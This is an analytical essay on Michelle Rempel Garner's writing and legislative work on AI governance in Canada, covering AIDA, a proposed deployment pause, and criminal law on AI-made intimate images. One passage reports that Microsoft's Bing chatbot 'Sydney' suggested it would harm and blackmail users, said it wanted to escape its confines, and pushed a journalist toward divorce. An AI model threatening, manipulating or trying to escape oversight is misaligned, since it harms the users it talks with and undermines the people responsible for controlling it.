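# Michelle Rempel Garner's Substack essays on artificial intelligence and its governance

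## The author, the newsletter and Canada's unfinished AI law

Michelle Rempel Garner is a Conservative member of Canada's House of Commons for the riding of Calgary Nose Hill. Since January 2023 she has published essays on artificial intelligence in her email newsletter on Substack. She mainly argues that AI changes faster than legislatures can follow. On that basis, she demands that the Canadian government take steps ranging from slowing the public release of new AI systems to lowering immigration. When she began, Parliament was already considering a bill on the subject, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It never passed, and Canada still has no statute devoted to AI.

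Rempel Garner has sat in the Commons since 2011. Under Stephen Harper she was parliamentary secretary to the environment minister and then Minister of State for Western Economic Diversification, a junior ministerial post. According to her newsletter's introductory page, *About the MRG Substack*, she was then the youngest woman ever to have served in a Canadian cabinet. In opposition she has been her party's shadow minister, or lead critic, for natural resources, health, industry and immigration. The industry and immigration roles are the most relevant to her AI essays, because the industry committee later studied AIDA and her argument about AI and jobs ends with a demand about immigration. Before politics she managed sponsored research and intellectual property at universities.

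Rempel Garner was not an opponent of new technology when she took up AI. In February 2022 she moved a private member's bill (one from a member who is not a minister) requiring the finance department to draw up a policy for the growth of crypto assets. Hemmadi (2023) notes in *Rempel Garner, Deacon form multi-partisan ‘emerging tech caucus’* that the bill failed. She proposed the caucus to Senator Colin Deacon during a conversation about ChatGPT, and the two launched it in May 2023 as a forum where members of both chambers and all parties could hear from industry, academics and civil society every week or two. The caucus cannot summon witnesses or amend bills, so its value depends on how its members use what they learn in their other work.

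Her other formal role on AI was at the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organization of parliaments. In October 2024 she and Neema Lugangira, a Tanzanian member of parliament, presented a resolution there on AI, democracy and human rights. The assembly adopted the non-binding resolution, which has 25 action points and, according to the Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2024), recognizes that AI affects women and girls disproportionately.

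### The newsletter

Rempel Garner tells readers that she writes everything in the newsletter herself, without talking points or speech writers, though she names a co-author on one of the AI essays. The introductory page also carries an authorization from her official agent, the person who handles a candidate's money under Canadian election law, so the newsletter is best read as a politician's advocacy as well as commentary.

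AI is a small part of it. The archive of Rempel Garner (2026) lists twelve posts between 13 February and 5 August 2026, roughly one a fortnight. Five concern immigration, and only one of those five is also mainly about AI. Over the newsletter's whole run at least six pieces have AI as their main subject, though there may be others from 2024, 2025 or the autumn of 2026:

- January 2023: *Government + AI = does not compute*. Governments built on the assumption that humans are the highest intelligence are unready for machines that match them.
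- February 2023: *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Research should go on while governments consider pausing the release of risky new systems to the mass public.
- 20 April 2023: *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind.* Parliament should shelve AIDA and start again from agreed principles.
- November 2023: *Your ex used AI to create intimate images of you*. The criminal law on sharing intimate images may not reach images that AI made.
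- Summer 2025: an essay on AI and entry-level work, which the *Western Standard*, an Alberta news outlet, reprinted. Ottawa should sharply cut temporary foreign labour so that young Canadians can get the entry-level jobs that remain.
- 13 February 2026: *Immigration intakes don't account for the impact of AI. They should.* Immigration policy should change because the economy has.

Only the April 2023 and February 2026 posts have exact dates. Rempel Garner published the first essay in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, as the second in a series that month. Her April post misdates it to January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The piece with Marcus refers to the release of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot "earlier this month", so it dates from February 2023. The essay on sexual images is undated, but it mentions a debate the previous month on Bill S-12, a sex-offender registry bill,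 and a New Jersey student's CNN interview the previous day, which both point to early November 2023. The jobs essay is the hardest to date. It belongs to a summer series and cites a May 2025 forecast about white-collar jobs by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

She reuses material between her newsletter and her work in the House. She delivered the April 2023 post almost word for word as a speech on the day it appeared, as shown by the transcript at openparliament.ca (2023), a site that republishes parliamentary debates. In the speech, she replaced the expletive in her reaction to ChatGPT with "a word I am not supposed to say in this place".

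### The speech of December 2022

Before writing any of these essays, she first raised the subject in the House on 5 December 2022 (House of Commons, 2022), during debate on Bill C-32, which put the government's fall economic statement into law. Five days earlier, the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

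She spent most of her ten minutes on subjects other than AI. openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #141 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) shows that she opened with Cassandra, the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed, and moved through public debt, unfunded pensions, stagflation and energy security. Then she turned to generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code, and told members that nobody had ever raised it in the House: "not once, I checked". She urged them to look up ChatGPT.

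Rempel Garner had asked the chatbot to introduce itself to the House and argue against its own regulation, and she read out the result. According to the passage, the technology would improve productivity and decisions and make services more efficient, while regulation would hinder research and put a barrier in front of people who wanted to use it. She called this asking the program to do "its own GR" (government relations, or lobbying). She added that she had generated "this speech" with the tool, though she identified only that passage as the chatbot's.

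Her predictions had mixed results. She said that ChatGPT would likely displace lawyers within the next year, which did not happen. By 2025 she was reporting, from dinner-party conversation, that law firms were finding junior associates harder to justify, a much smaller effect. She did better on education. She asked which student would still write an academic paper unaided, and less than three months later she and Marcus pointed to colleges scrambling to deal with plagiarism. Her larger warning was that AI might displace large numbers of white-collar workers during a recession, when the government had no money left to retrain them.

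Only one of the three MPs who questioned Rempel Garner took up AI. The Liberal Mark Gerretsen said he would stick to the first half of the speech, on spending, and Rachel Blaney of the New Democrats asked about homeless seniors. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois did raise AI, but used it to ask about employment insurance reform. Rempel Garner gave him a thin answer, calling for training in the ethics and use of AI, and for fewer taxes and regulations in other parts of the economy so that growth could pay for the disruption. She had no proposal yet for governing AI itself.

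In the summer of 2025, Rempel Garner wrote that she had raised AI's threat to jobs in the Canadian House of Commons in late 2022, adding, "I believe I was the first legislator in the world to do so". Taken broadly, that belief is mistaken. A British House of Commons committee examined the effect of robotics and AI on employment in an October 2016 report. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to monitor the jobs that robots would create and destroy. In January 2018, US Representative Darren Soto introduced an AI JOBS Act that would have required the Labor Department to report on AI and the workforce.

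A narrower version may well be true. ChatGPT was five days old, and few legislators anywhere can have had time to link it to white-collar job losses in a chamber speech. Her statement on the day was narrower still, since it concerned only generative AI and only the Canadian House. But the House had debated AIDA on 28 November 2022, a week before she spoke, as the later record at openparliament.ca confirms. Members had therefore already considered AI, though not the kind she was talking about.

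The Cassandra label was still in use, at least as a joke, in October 2023. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal who by then co-chaired the technology caucus with Rempel Garner, told the House that month that she had "a lot more credibility than that", according to openparliament.ca.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government tabled AIDA in June 2022 as one of three acts in Bill C-27. One of the others would have rewritten the privacy rules for companies that handle personal information, and the other would have created a tribunal for disputes under those rules. AIDA would have applied to businesses that designed, supplied or ran AI systems across provincial or national borders, but not to federal government institutions.

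The core duties applied to companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. They would have had to identify the risks of harm and biased output, take steps to reduce them, and check that the steps worked. They would also have had to publish a plain-language description of each system and notify the minister if it caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. "Harm" covered physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to property and economic loss. Fines for violations could have reached $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater. Building AI on unlawfully obtained personal information, and knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that went on to do serious harm, would have been separate criminal offences, with prison terms of up to five years less a day.

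The bill did not define "high-impact", so a company reading it in 2022 could not tell whether it applied to its products. Cabinet would supply the definition later by regulation, along with most of the detail of what companies had to do. *Canada sits on the fence in regulating AI*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, called AIDA "an empty bucket of a law". The government defended this approach on the grounds that ministers can amend a regulation far more quickly than Parliament can amend a statute.

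Rempel Garner objected that this took the important decisions away from elected legislators and put them behind closed doors. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law at the University of Toronto, took the opposite view in a submission to the committee studying the bill. She called leaving the detail to regulations "a sound decision", because regulations can be more technical, draw on expert help and be amended more efficiently. She also wanted the commissioner who would enforce the act to stay aligned with the elected government, because she thought an independent one would focus on harms at the expense of innovation.

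Hadfield has the stronger argument about speed once a framework exists. But AIDA's framework did not exist yet, and the government did not expect the act to take effect before 2025. Until then, Canada would have had neither settled rules nor a parliamentary debate about what they should be, and on that point Rempel Garner's complaint holds. The government partly conceded this in the autumn of 2023, when it proposed amendments that wrote classes of high-impact systems into the bill, including AI used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts, and added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

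By then the bill was moving slowly. It passed second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle, on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). That was four days after Rempel Garner had asked the House to shelve AIDA. The industry committee then took up the bill and had not finished when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session and the bill with it. The Liberals won the April election under Mark Carney and did not reintroduce AIDA.

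### Canada in late 2026

Carney appointed a minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, and in June 2026 the government issued a national strategy called AI for All. The government did not introduce an AI statute with it. Ministers are relying on privacy law and online safety bills to protect people from harm from AI, but these cover AI only where it involves personal data or affects what people see on a platform.

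The online safety effort also has a poor record. Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, died in the same prorogation as AIDA. Unpublished's *As feds look to criminalize deepfakes, advocates want a way to erase* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the office of Marc Miller, the minister responsible for a replacement, could give no date for one, though a spokeswoman said an expert group was considering synthetic imagery. The government has since tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts it as the government's third attempt at online harms legislation, after a failed consultation in 2021 and Bill C-63.

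Conservatives are not the only critics of this approach. *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians* (Marx, 2026), published in *The Tyee*, a left-leaning British Columbia outlet, argues that the public is right to worry about AI and that Carney and his ministers have treated its reluctance as ignorance. Rempel Garner had similarly said that an earlier Liberal government was not taking the risks seriously.

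The Conservatives have been clearer about what they reject than about how they would govern AI as a whole. Rempel Garner and her party opposed Bill C-63, particularly its plan for a new digital regulator. That opposition is in tension with a proposal she and Marcus made in February 2023 for public authorities, modelled on drug regulators, to evaluate major AI products before their release. She has also put forward bills of her own, and in April 2026 she wrote that Canada needs more digital protection for children but questioned whether a social media ban is the best way to provide it.

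## Why she says government is too slow, and what she proposed in 2023

Rempel Garner worked out a plan for governing AI in three essays between January and April 2023, and in May she launched a caucus to pursue part of it.

### Institutions built for humans

The January essay, *Government + AI = does not compute*, mostly describes the problem. Rempel Garner begins with the economy, writing that people were already comparing ChatGPT's potential with that of electricity and steam engines, and that social unrest often follows when a technology disrupts an economy quickly. She then turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses humans across tasks and that, in this essay, she expects might also be sentient. She is certain that AGI will come, probably in the short to medium term, and says many governments have been almost silent about it.

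She thought the governments that were acting were mostly writing narrow rules with penalties attached, such as AIDA, and leaving existing departments to enforce them. Such rules come after companies have put a technology to use, and the bureaucracy that enforces them predates the digital economy. She compared this approach to using a VCR to play an MP4.

Her more unusual argument is that governments assume humans are "the apex of intelligence and worth", and so judge every technology and every other form of life by its usefulness to people. She uses fire as an example. The law lets a person heat a house with fire but forbids them to burn down someone else's. Both rules apply to the person, because fire makes no decisions. She then asks what governments would do if people made fire sentient and able to decide what to burn in its own interest. Rules for users would no longer control the outcome,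 and the fire might start to consider how useful humans are to it.

The fire example treats two separate questions as one: whether the fire can feel, which affects what people owe it, and whether it can act on its own, which affects who is responsible for the damage. The question of responsibility arises even if the fire feels nothing. The law already deals with something similar when a dog bites someone, since the dog chooses whom to bite but the owner is often liable. That liability assumes the owner could have restrained the dog, so her example is most useful for thinking about systems that nobody can reliably restrain, sentient or not. By April she had dropped sentience from her definition of AGI but still used the fire example.

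She thought governments could fund broad research that private investors would not pay for, and could set and enforce limits on how people develop and use a technology. She also counted their accountability to the public as a lever, since it obliges them to prevent unrest, although that is more a motive than a tool. But she argued that governments had not yet brought people successfully through the shifts from farming to industry and then to digital work, and that many inequalities were still growing. She asked the government and Parliament to urgently study AGI in 2023, a small request given the scale of the problem she described.

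### Pausing releases while research continues

In February she asked for much more, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, written with Marcus. They built their case on the chatbot in Microsoft's new Bing search engine, which the company called Sydney internally. Within about a week of its launch, the chatbot was making headlines for messages suggesting that it would harm and blackmail users and that it wanted to escape its confines. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* was awed by it at first, but in a two-hour conversation it declared its love for him and tried to push him towards a divorce.

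Rempel Garner and Marcus's argument depends most on similar incidents that had occurred months before the public launch. They concluded that Microsoft, which was racing Google in 2023, had "likely" known of these incidents when it released Sydney. The company had already withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it began producing racist abuse. By April Rempel Garner had dropped the "likely" and wrote that the release of Sydney "proves" the industry cannot regulate itself. The launch is decent evidence that competition can override a company's caution, but one launch by one company can't prove her broader claim.

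The rest of their evidence supports the proposal less directly. A science fiction publisher had stopped taking submissions because it was flooded with machine-written stories. A flood like that requires a great many users, so a small trial would probably have missed the problem. Another chatbot company, Replika, changed its policies after the Sydney affair and left some users in acute distress. The harm came from changing a product that people were already attached to, so restricting chatbots carries risks too.

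Rempel Garner and Marcus saw three options. Governments could keep trusting companies to regulate themselves, which the two rejected because social media companies had so often disregarded the consequences of their products. Governments could ban the new systems, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had recently proposed, but a ban might deprive the world of advances in science and medicine. Rempel Garner and Marcus chose the third option, which was to allow research under controls but pause large-scale deployment, such as the rapid release of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

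Their main model was drug regulation. A manufacturer tries a new drug on a small group first, moves to larger groups only when it has enough evidence to convince the regulator that the drug is safe, and sells to the public only after that. The authors also pointed to the ethics boards that vet publicly funded research affecting humans, and suggested similar oversight for technology companies because chatbots had proved able to manipulate people. Under their proposal, a public authority would examine carefully specified evidence of safety before a company released a major new AI application. Companies would probably also have to be more open about how they make release decisions, and misuse would carry severe penalties. As a cautionary example, they cited thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects after weak oversight let it onto the market.

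They left open how many users make a deployment "large-scale", and they gave two different end points for the pause. In one passage, it lasts until an effective safety framework exists, which legislators could create. In another, it lasts until "we can be assured of the safety" of technologies that the world does not fully understand, which could take decades. The analogy with drugs is also loose, because a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated purpose, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything and its maker can change it the day after approval.

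Marcus later dealt with some of this. He cited the essay when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. In written answers to senators afterward, he kept the idea of a drug-style regulator and something like clinical trials, and added audits after release (Marcus, 2023). Those audits would catch at least some of the problems that appear only with mass use or after an update.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a much better-known call for a pause. Its open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced model. The letter would have let companies keep releasing models they had already trained to any number of people, while the February proposal would have let them train stronger models but not release them to the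 mass public. A pause on release is the better remedy if the danger comes from millions of people using an untested product, but it does nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory, for example because someone might steal it.

According to BetaKit's *Caucus group launched to deal with emerging technology like AI, blockchain*, Senator Deacon, her partner in the technology caucus, rejected the letter's proposed pause as unreasonable because only responsible developers would stop while "bad actors will continue to move ahead." This objection is weaker against a deployment pause, because a government can keep an unapproved product off its own market whatever developers do elsewhere. But a deployment pause in Canada alone would mainly have kept new chatbots away from Canadians.

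In late 2026, the argument is mostly about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants laws to slow the most advanced work. His company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this falls short and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement.

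### The case against AIDA

By April, Rempel Garner was directing her criticism at AIDA. In *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind.*, which was also her Commons speech on Bill C-27, she compared reading AIDA after ChatGPT to reading a bill on scribes and calligraphers four months after the printing press arrived. She argued that the technology had advanced rapidly since the government drafted the bill, and that far more people were using it than the drafters could have foreseen. She pointed again to Sydney, as well as to increasingly realistic deepfakes and a man who had allegedly killed himself after exchanges with a chatbot.

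She objected that AIDA moved decisions from legislators to regulators, focused on punishment and neglected Canada's place in an AI-driven economy. She also thought the process was too rigid, and the final regulations were still years away.

Some of these objections conflict with each other. Cabinet would have decided which systems AIDA covered, so it could have added chatbots without a new act. The gaps she disliked on democratic grounds also made the bill less likely to become outdated. Her complaint about punishment is also awkward because she and Marcus had called for severe penalties two months earlier.

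Her complaint about timing was well founded. Deacon told BetaKit in May 2023 that the bill was probably a year from passing and that the regulations would take another two or three years. On that estimate, AIDA's working rules would have been ready between mid-2026 and mid-2027. In evidence published by the House of Commons, a witness shared her concern about who would hold power, criticizing AIDA for centralizing it in the industry department and its minister.

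Her tone was milder in the exchange after the speech. She told a Liberal member that she was "not speaking maliciously against AIDA", which she said was drafted before the technology advanced, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. She wanted the government to take AIDA out of C-27, where it had been "tacked on as an afterthought", so that members could consider the privacy and AI provisions separately.

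In AIDA's place, she wanted Parliament to educate itself about AI, agree on principles and direct the government to use them. She suggested seven, and said the list was incomplete:

1. Take a global approach. Experts feared a patchwork of national rules, and she was drawn to a proposal by Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international AI agency modelled on the one for civil aviation.
2. Champion research and check safety. This was the deployment pause again, with drug trials as the model.
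3. Get alignment right. Alignment means making an AI system act as intended and without harming people. She saw a role for government because companies were racing to release products while the problem remained unsolved.
4. Teach people to use AI. Workers would need new skills, such as writing prompts, and new AI businesses would need room to thrive.
5. Address privacy and intellectual property. She raised concerns about how developers obtained their training data and about who owns what the models produce.
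6. Be nimble. Rigid definitions date quickly and clumsy interventions could stop useful growth, so people with expertise in AI should lead the work, in an open relationship with Parliament and the public.
7. Ask how to approach technology that could surpass human abilities. Here she repeated the argument about fire.

Several of these are topics for debate more than principles anyone could act on. A minister could not use the fifth to decide whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books. When René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois asked about the data behind ChatGPT, Rempel Garner agreed that there were "no rules around this" and said countries would have to solve the problem together. Her reply also points to a conflict between the first and sixth principles, because international agreements tend to be slow. The second and fourth conflict too, since workers can't practise on new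 tools that the government is keeping from the public.

The seventh principle probably seemed the most remote to members in 2023. Amodei now says AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but few people would still call her question premature.

### The Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology

She could start educating Parliament herself, and in May 2023 she and Deacon launched the Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology. The caucus took its purpose directly from her argument, describing itself as a response to technologies that companies deploy "faster than the speed of government", sometimes harming growth, health and safety. Deacon and Rempel Garner told Hemmadi that at least eight senators had joined by the launch and that MPs from every party had taken part, but they would not name them. Brian Masse, a New Democrat,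 became a co-chair alongside Housefather.

Deacon offered more than she did on how to speed up regulation. In June 2023, he told senators that "we regulate in decades" while the technologies change every month (Senate of Canada, *Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology*, 2023). He recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision and both sides learn from the results. He also wanted the government to accept technical standards as equivalent to regulations, because standards are easier to update.

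The caucus held discussions with people from Canada and abroad over the summer, then issued a report. Goldberg lists its five main conclusions in *Emerging technology policy*. Parliament needs more cross-party forums on subjects like AI. Canada can benefit from working with other countries, and should consider how their approaches might suit it. Standards and other tools could help until legislation takes effect, and the government should look for more agile ways to regulate.

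Goldberg welcomed these conclusions, but only the one about standards points to something officials could have used straight away, and none takes up the deployment pause. The group's need to agree across party lines may explain these limits. It is unclear whether the caucus kept meeting after the autumn of 2023.

Rempel Garner had hoped that members would find common ground on AI before the parties took fixed positions. By 30 November 2023 that was already difficult. According to a summary by openparliament.ca, the House spent an hour that day on a motion to split C-27 into separate privacy and AI bills, and the Conservatives, who called AIDA weak and outdated, also raised the housing crisis and competition among banks. Rempel Garner (2023) told another member that he did not understand what the House had just voted on. She had moved to adjourn the debate, she explained, so that the House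 could decide on the split, but the bill was never divided.

### Speed, delegation and expertise

Rempel Garner wants rules that change as fast as AI does, and she wants elected members to debate them in public. These aims are hard to combine, because rules usually change fastest when legislators leave the details to regulators, as AIDA did.

Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, defended this kind of delegation in *Policy Options* in September 2023. She pointed out that Canadian securities legislation contains some general prohibitions, while the vast majority of the standards are in regulations and similar instruments. Regulators are always catching up with the latest financial product, yet they still manage to protect investors. Competition law similarly relies on regulations and guidelines. Quaid saw no reason why AI couldn't be regulated the same way.

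Quaid admitted that AIDA had unusually little content for a law of this kind and that it contained no process for making the regulations after it passed. She proposed writing periodic reviews into the act, perhaps every two to five years. If Parliament carried out those reviews, they would meet much of Rempel Garner's objection, because regulators could act quickly between reviews and elected members would regularly reconsider the subject. Rempel Garner's call for an "open relationship with Parliament" suggests a similar approach, but she never described a mechanism.

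The two disagreed most sharply about delay. Quaid called the advice to "do better, not faster" seductive but wrong. She argued that every year without rules lets powerful companies shape the market to suit themselves and makes the result harder to undo. Events have favoured Quaid on this point. Shelving AIDA made sense if a better law was going to follow soon, but none has, and Geist (2026) notes in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government had no plans for one in June 2026. Rempel Garner was in opposition throughout and could not make a government legislate, so she is not chiefly to blame, but her plan depended on governments moving faster than she said they could. She also has not kept up the pressure for a general AI law, and none of the posts she published between February and August 2026 is mainly about one.

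Rempel Garner's first principle was international coordination, so that countries would regulate well together. It has also been useful to people who want to wait, because if the largest countries decline to regulate, it can become a reason for Canada to do very little. In 2025, according to The Logic, AI minister Evan Solomon said the United States and China had no desire for constraints, so Ottawa would not seek rules unique to Canada.

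Rempel Garner and Marcus wrote that most governments lack the nimbleness "or frankly knowledge" to keep up with AI, but their proposed deployment pause would have public authorities judge whether new systems were safe. The drug model partly resolves this, because manufacturers run the trials and have to persuade the regulator, and judging evidence takes less knowledge than producing it. But the regulator still has to recognize good evidence, and in early 2023 there was no agreed test for the safety of a general-purpose chatbot. An authority without its own specialists would have had to use tests from the companies it was reviewing.

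Rempel Garner expected outsiders to supply the missing knowledge. She said recommendations should come from "industry and academics who have a really good understanding", a remark Tim Boucher quoted on his blog while following AIDA. Boucher thought this left out the people who use the products. He argued that companies have a strong interest in showing their technology in an ideal light and that academics mostly know it through theory and critique. Lawmakers who consult only those two groups would therefore get practical knowledge of the products only from the companies selling them.

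In April she had also asked for input from civil society, so the remark was only part of her position. But an advocacy group differs from a person who spends hours a day with a chatbot, and her own best example supports Boucher. Microsoft had evidence of Sydney's behaviour for months, and the public learned how serious it was from people like Roose, who talked to it.

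## AI-made sexual images and the gap in criminal law

In November 2023, Rempel Garner asked the government to make sure that the crime of sharing intimate images without consent also covered images made with AI. This was a much smaller request than a plan for governing AI. Parliament passed the change in June 2026, so the episode is a fair test of her claim that legislatures are slow, in a case where few people disputed the goal.

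Rempel Garner made the request in *Your ex used AI to create intimate images of you*, whose full title adds that passing them on to friends "might not be illegal". She wrote that a student had been interviewed the day before, and CNN's *High schooler calls for AI regulations* (2023) dates that interview to 4 November, so the essay dates from 5 November.

Rempel Garner asked readers to imagine learning that an AI-made sex tape of them was circulating on their friends' phones. She wrote that apps already let almost anyone produce a realistic nude of anyone else. She compared the danger to the cases of two teenagers, Amanda Todd and Rehtaeh Parsons, who died in 2012 and 2013 after others circulated sexual images of them. Their deaths led Parliament to create the existing offence in 2014. Because those images were real photographs, the two cases illustrate the harm but not the gap in the law.

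She was careful in describing the law, writing of a "potential loophole". She relied partly on a 2021 brief in which a research centre at Western University asked Parliament to criminalize both making and distributing sexual deepfakes. In October 2023 she had suggested using Bill S-12, the sex-offender registry bill, to change the definition of an intimate image, but Parliament fast-tracked that bill with few amendments.

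### The wording of section 162.1

Section 162.1 of the Criminal Code made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone while knowing that the person had not consented, or being reckless about it. The maximum sentence was five years. To count, an image had to be a "visual recording of a person", made by any means, and meet three conditions:

- The person was nude, was exposing "his or her genital organs or anal region or her breasts", or was engaged in explicit sexual activity.
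- The circumstances at the time of the recording gave the person a reasonable expectation of privacy.
- The person still had that expectation when the accused shared the image.

An AI-made nude fits this definition badly. No camera recorded the woman it appears to show, the breasts are not hers, and there was no recording during which she could have expected privacy. privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026) therefore concludes that the definition assumes a real person who was at least present during the recording.

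Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thought the courts could still convict. He accepted that on a plain reading the image must show the person's own body, but the Supreme Court has allowed judges to depart from a strict reading that would defeat a law's purpose. Otherwise, he argued, a man could doctor a real nude of his partner before posting it and then say the body was not hers. In 2013, a government working group had warned that altered images could give an accused person an easy defence, and advised that the offence not require an unaltered image. Parliament did not put that advice into the text. No court had settled the question when Rempel Garner wrote, so her wording, "might not be illegal", was about right.

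Children were better protected because the law on child sexual abuse material refers to a visual "representation", not a "recording". In 2023, a Quebec court had already sentenced a man under that law for deepfakes.

### Winnipeg, Burlington and Halifax

In December 2023, students at Collège Béliveau, a Winnipeg school for grades 7 to 12, reported that AI-altered nudes of female students were circulating online. Police closed the case two months later without charges. According to openparliament.ca, Rempel Garner told the House on 9 April 2024 that she had predicted such an incident and that police had laid no charges because of "ambiguity in the Criminal Code".

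The police were less definite. In CBC's *No criminal charges laid after AI-generated fake nudes of girls* (2024), a spokesperson said charges might not follow in such cases for several reasons, including problems with evidence, victims' wishes, the chance of a conviction and the "nuances of AI-related crimes and the law". The girls were also minors, and Winnipeg Free Press' *Police investigate ‘explicitly altered’ images of Winnipeg high school students* (2023) described the case as a child pornography investigation. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, told CBC that the child pornography laws did not quite cover the incident. Police elsewhere have since used those laws in similar cases. The RCMP (2026) charged two youths in the Northwest Territories who had allegedly used AI to make other youths appear nude, months before Parliament changed section 162.1. The Winnipeg case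 is therefore weak evidence for the loophole, which mainly affected adults.

The first ruling on an adult victim came from Burlington, Ontario, in October 2025, and reached the news in November. The White Hatter's *Deepfake Nudes and the Law* (2025) identifies it as R. v. Kapoor. A man was accused of sending two photos of his wife to a stranger on Snapchat. One showed her in a bra. In the other, someone had digitally placed her head on another woman's naked body. CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* (2025) reports that Justice Brian Puddington called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but ruled that it was not a crime under section 162.1. The first photo did not show enough nudity, and the second did not show the wife's body. The CP24 report describes only digital manipulation, though many people took the decision as a ruling on AI. The reasoning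 applies equally to AI images because it depends on whose body the image shows, not on the software that produced it.

A Halifax case, *R v MSK* (2026), dealt directly with AI-made images in the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia. The events began on 25 November 2023, less than three weeks after Rempel Garner's essay. A man took social media photos of five women who had gone to high school with him, used apps including Undress and Clothoff.io to make the women appear naked, and sent out the images, in some cases to the women themselves. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, but contested the charge under section 162.1.

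Judge Bronwyn Duffy rejected half of the supposed loophole, finding that the women did have a reasonable expectation of privacy, since nobody who posts a clothed photo on Facebook expects a stranger to turn it into a nude. But she decided that the images were not visual recordings of a person, and acquitted the accused on that charge in March 2026. She reasoned that people are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and that Parliament would hardly be amending the Code if it already covered AI images. To show the gap, she cited bills that included Rempel Garner's own, so a bill meant to secure convictions helped to justify the acquittal, though the government's bill, then in committee, was stronger evidence. The two guilty pleas also show that the old law could still produce convictions when the sender harassed his victims.

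### Bills C-412 and C-216

The Liberal government had proposed a different remedy in February 2024, the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63). The bill would have left section 162.1 unchanged but required social media companies, supervised by a new regulator, to take down intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

Rempel Garner attacked that omission in her April 2024 speech. She called the proposed regulator, made up of a commission, an ombudsperson and a supporting office, a "three-headed bureaucracy" that would send victims to a complaints department while the people who made the images escaped punishment. She also argued that a narrow amendment could pass with support from all parties, whereas C-63 was so contentious that the government had not yet scheduled a debate on it. Andrea Slane, who teaches legal studies at Ontario Tech University, similarly told CP24 later that a bill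 limited to the Criminal Code would probably pass quickly, while larger bills attract opposition to their other contents.

Rempel Garner's own bill was not narrow either. *Bill C-412* (House of Commons of Canada, 2024), which she introduced that September, combined three measures.

The first was a new offence of sharing a "false intimate image". This meant an image created or edited with software to falsely show a person as nude or engaged in sexual activity, "in a manner that is intended to make the recording appear authentic". The maximum sentence was five years, or ten if the image showed explicit sexual activity. The intention test was a weakness because someone who posted a convincing fake labelled "AI" could have argued that they never meant it to look real. The offence also did not cover making an image without sharing it, which the Western University brief had proposed to criminalize.

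The second dealt with online harassment. Sending repeated unwanted messages over the internet would explicitly be criminal harassment, and anonymity would count against the offender at sentencing. A court could order the disclosure of data to identify an anonymous sender if there was no other reasonable way to do so.

The third was a duty of care, a legal obligation on online platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors. The listed harms included sexually exploitative images of a minor, "whether altered or not", eating disorders, and addictive patterns of use. Users under 16 would get the most protective settings by default. Companies could face fines of up to $25 million, and minors or their parents could sue over serious harm. Platforms would need reliable age verification but could not require a digital ID, so many would end up estimating ages from faces or behaviour.

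C-412 lapsed when that Parliament ended in March 2025. Rempel Garner brought it back in June as *Bill C-216* (House of Commons of Canada, 2025), with the same deepfake offence and a narrower duty of care. She removed bullying, anxiety, depression, loneliness, and images that humiliate a minor without being sexually exploitative from the list of harms. She also dropped the requirement that a parent consent before a child first uses a platform. The Western Standard presented the new bill as a way to protect children without broad powers that could threaten civil liberties. In March 2026 Judge Duffy noted that the bill was still outside the order of precedence (the queue of private members' bills awaiting debate) and had no date for second reading.

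### Bill C-16

The government put a deepfake provision into Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, which it introduced on 9 December 2025. The bill expanded the definition of an intimate image to include any "visual representation" that shows an identifiable person as nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, if people are likely to mistake it for a real recording. Using "representation" instead of "recording" removes the problem that led to the Halifax acquittal. The new category has no privacy condition, and it depends on how real the image looks rather than on the intention test in Rempel Garner's bills.

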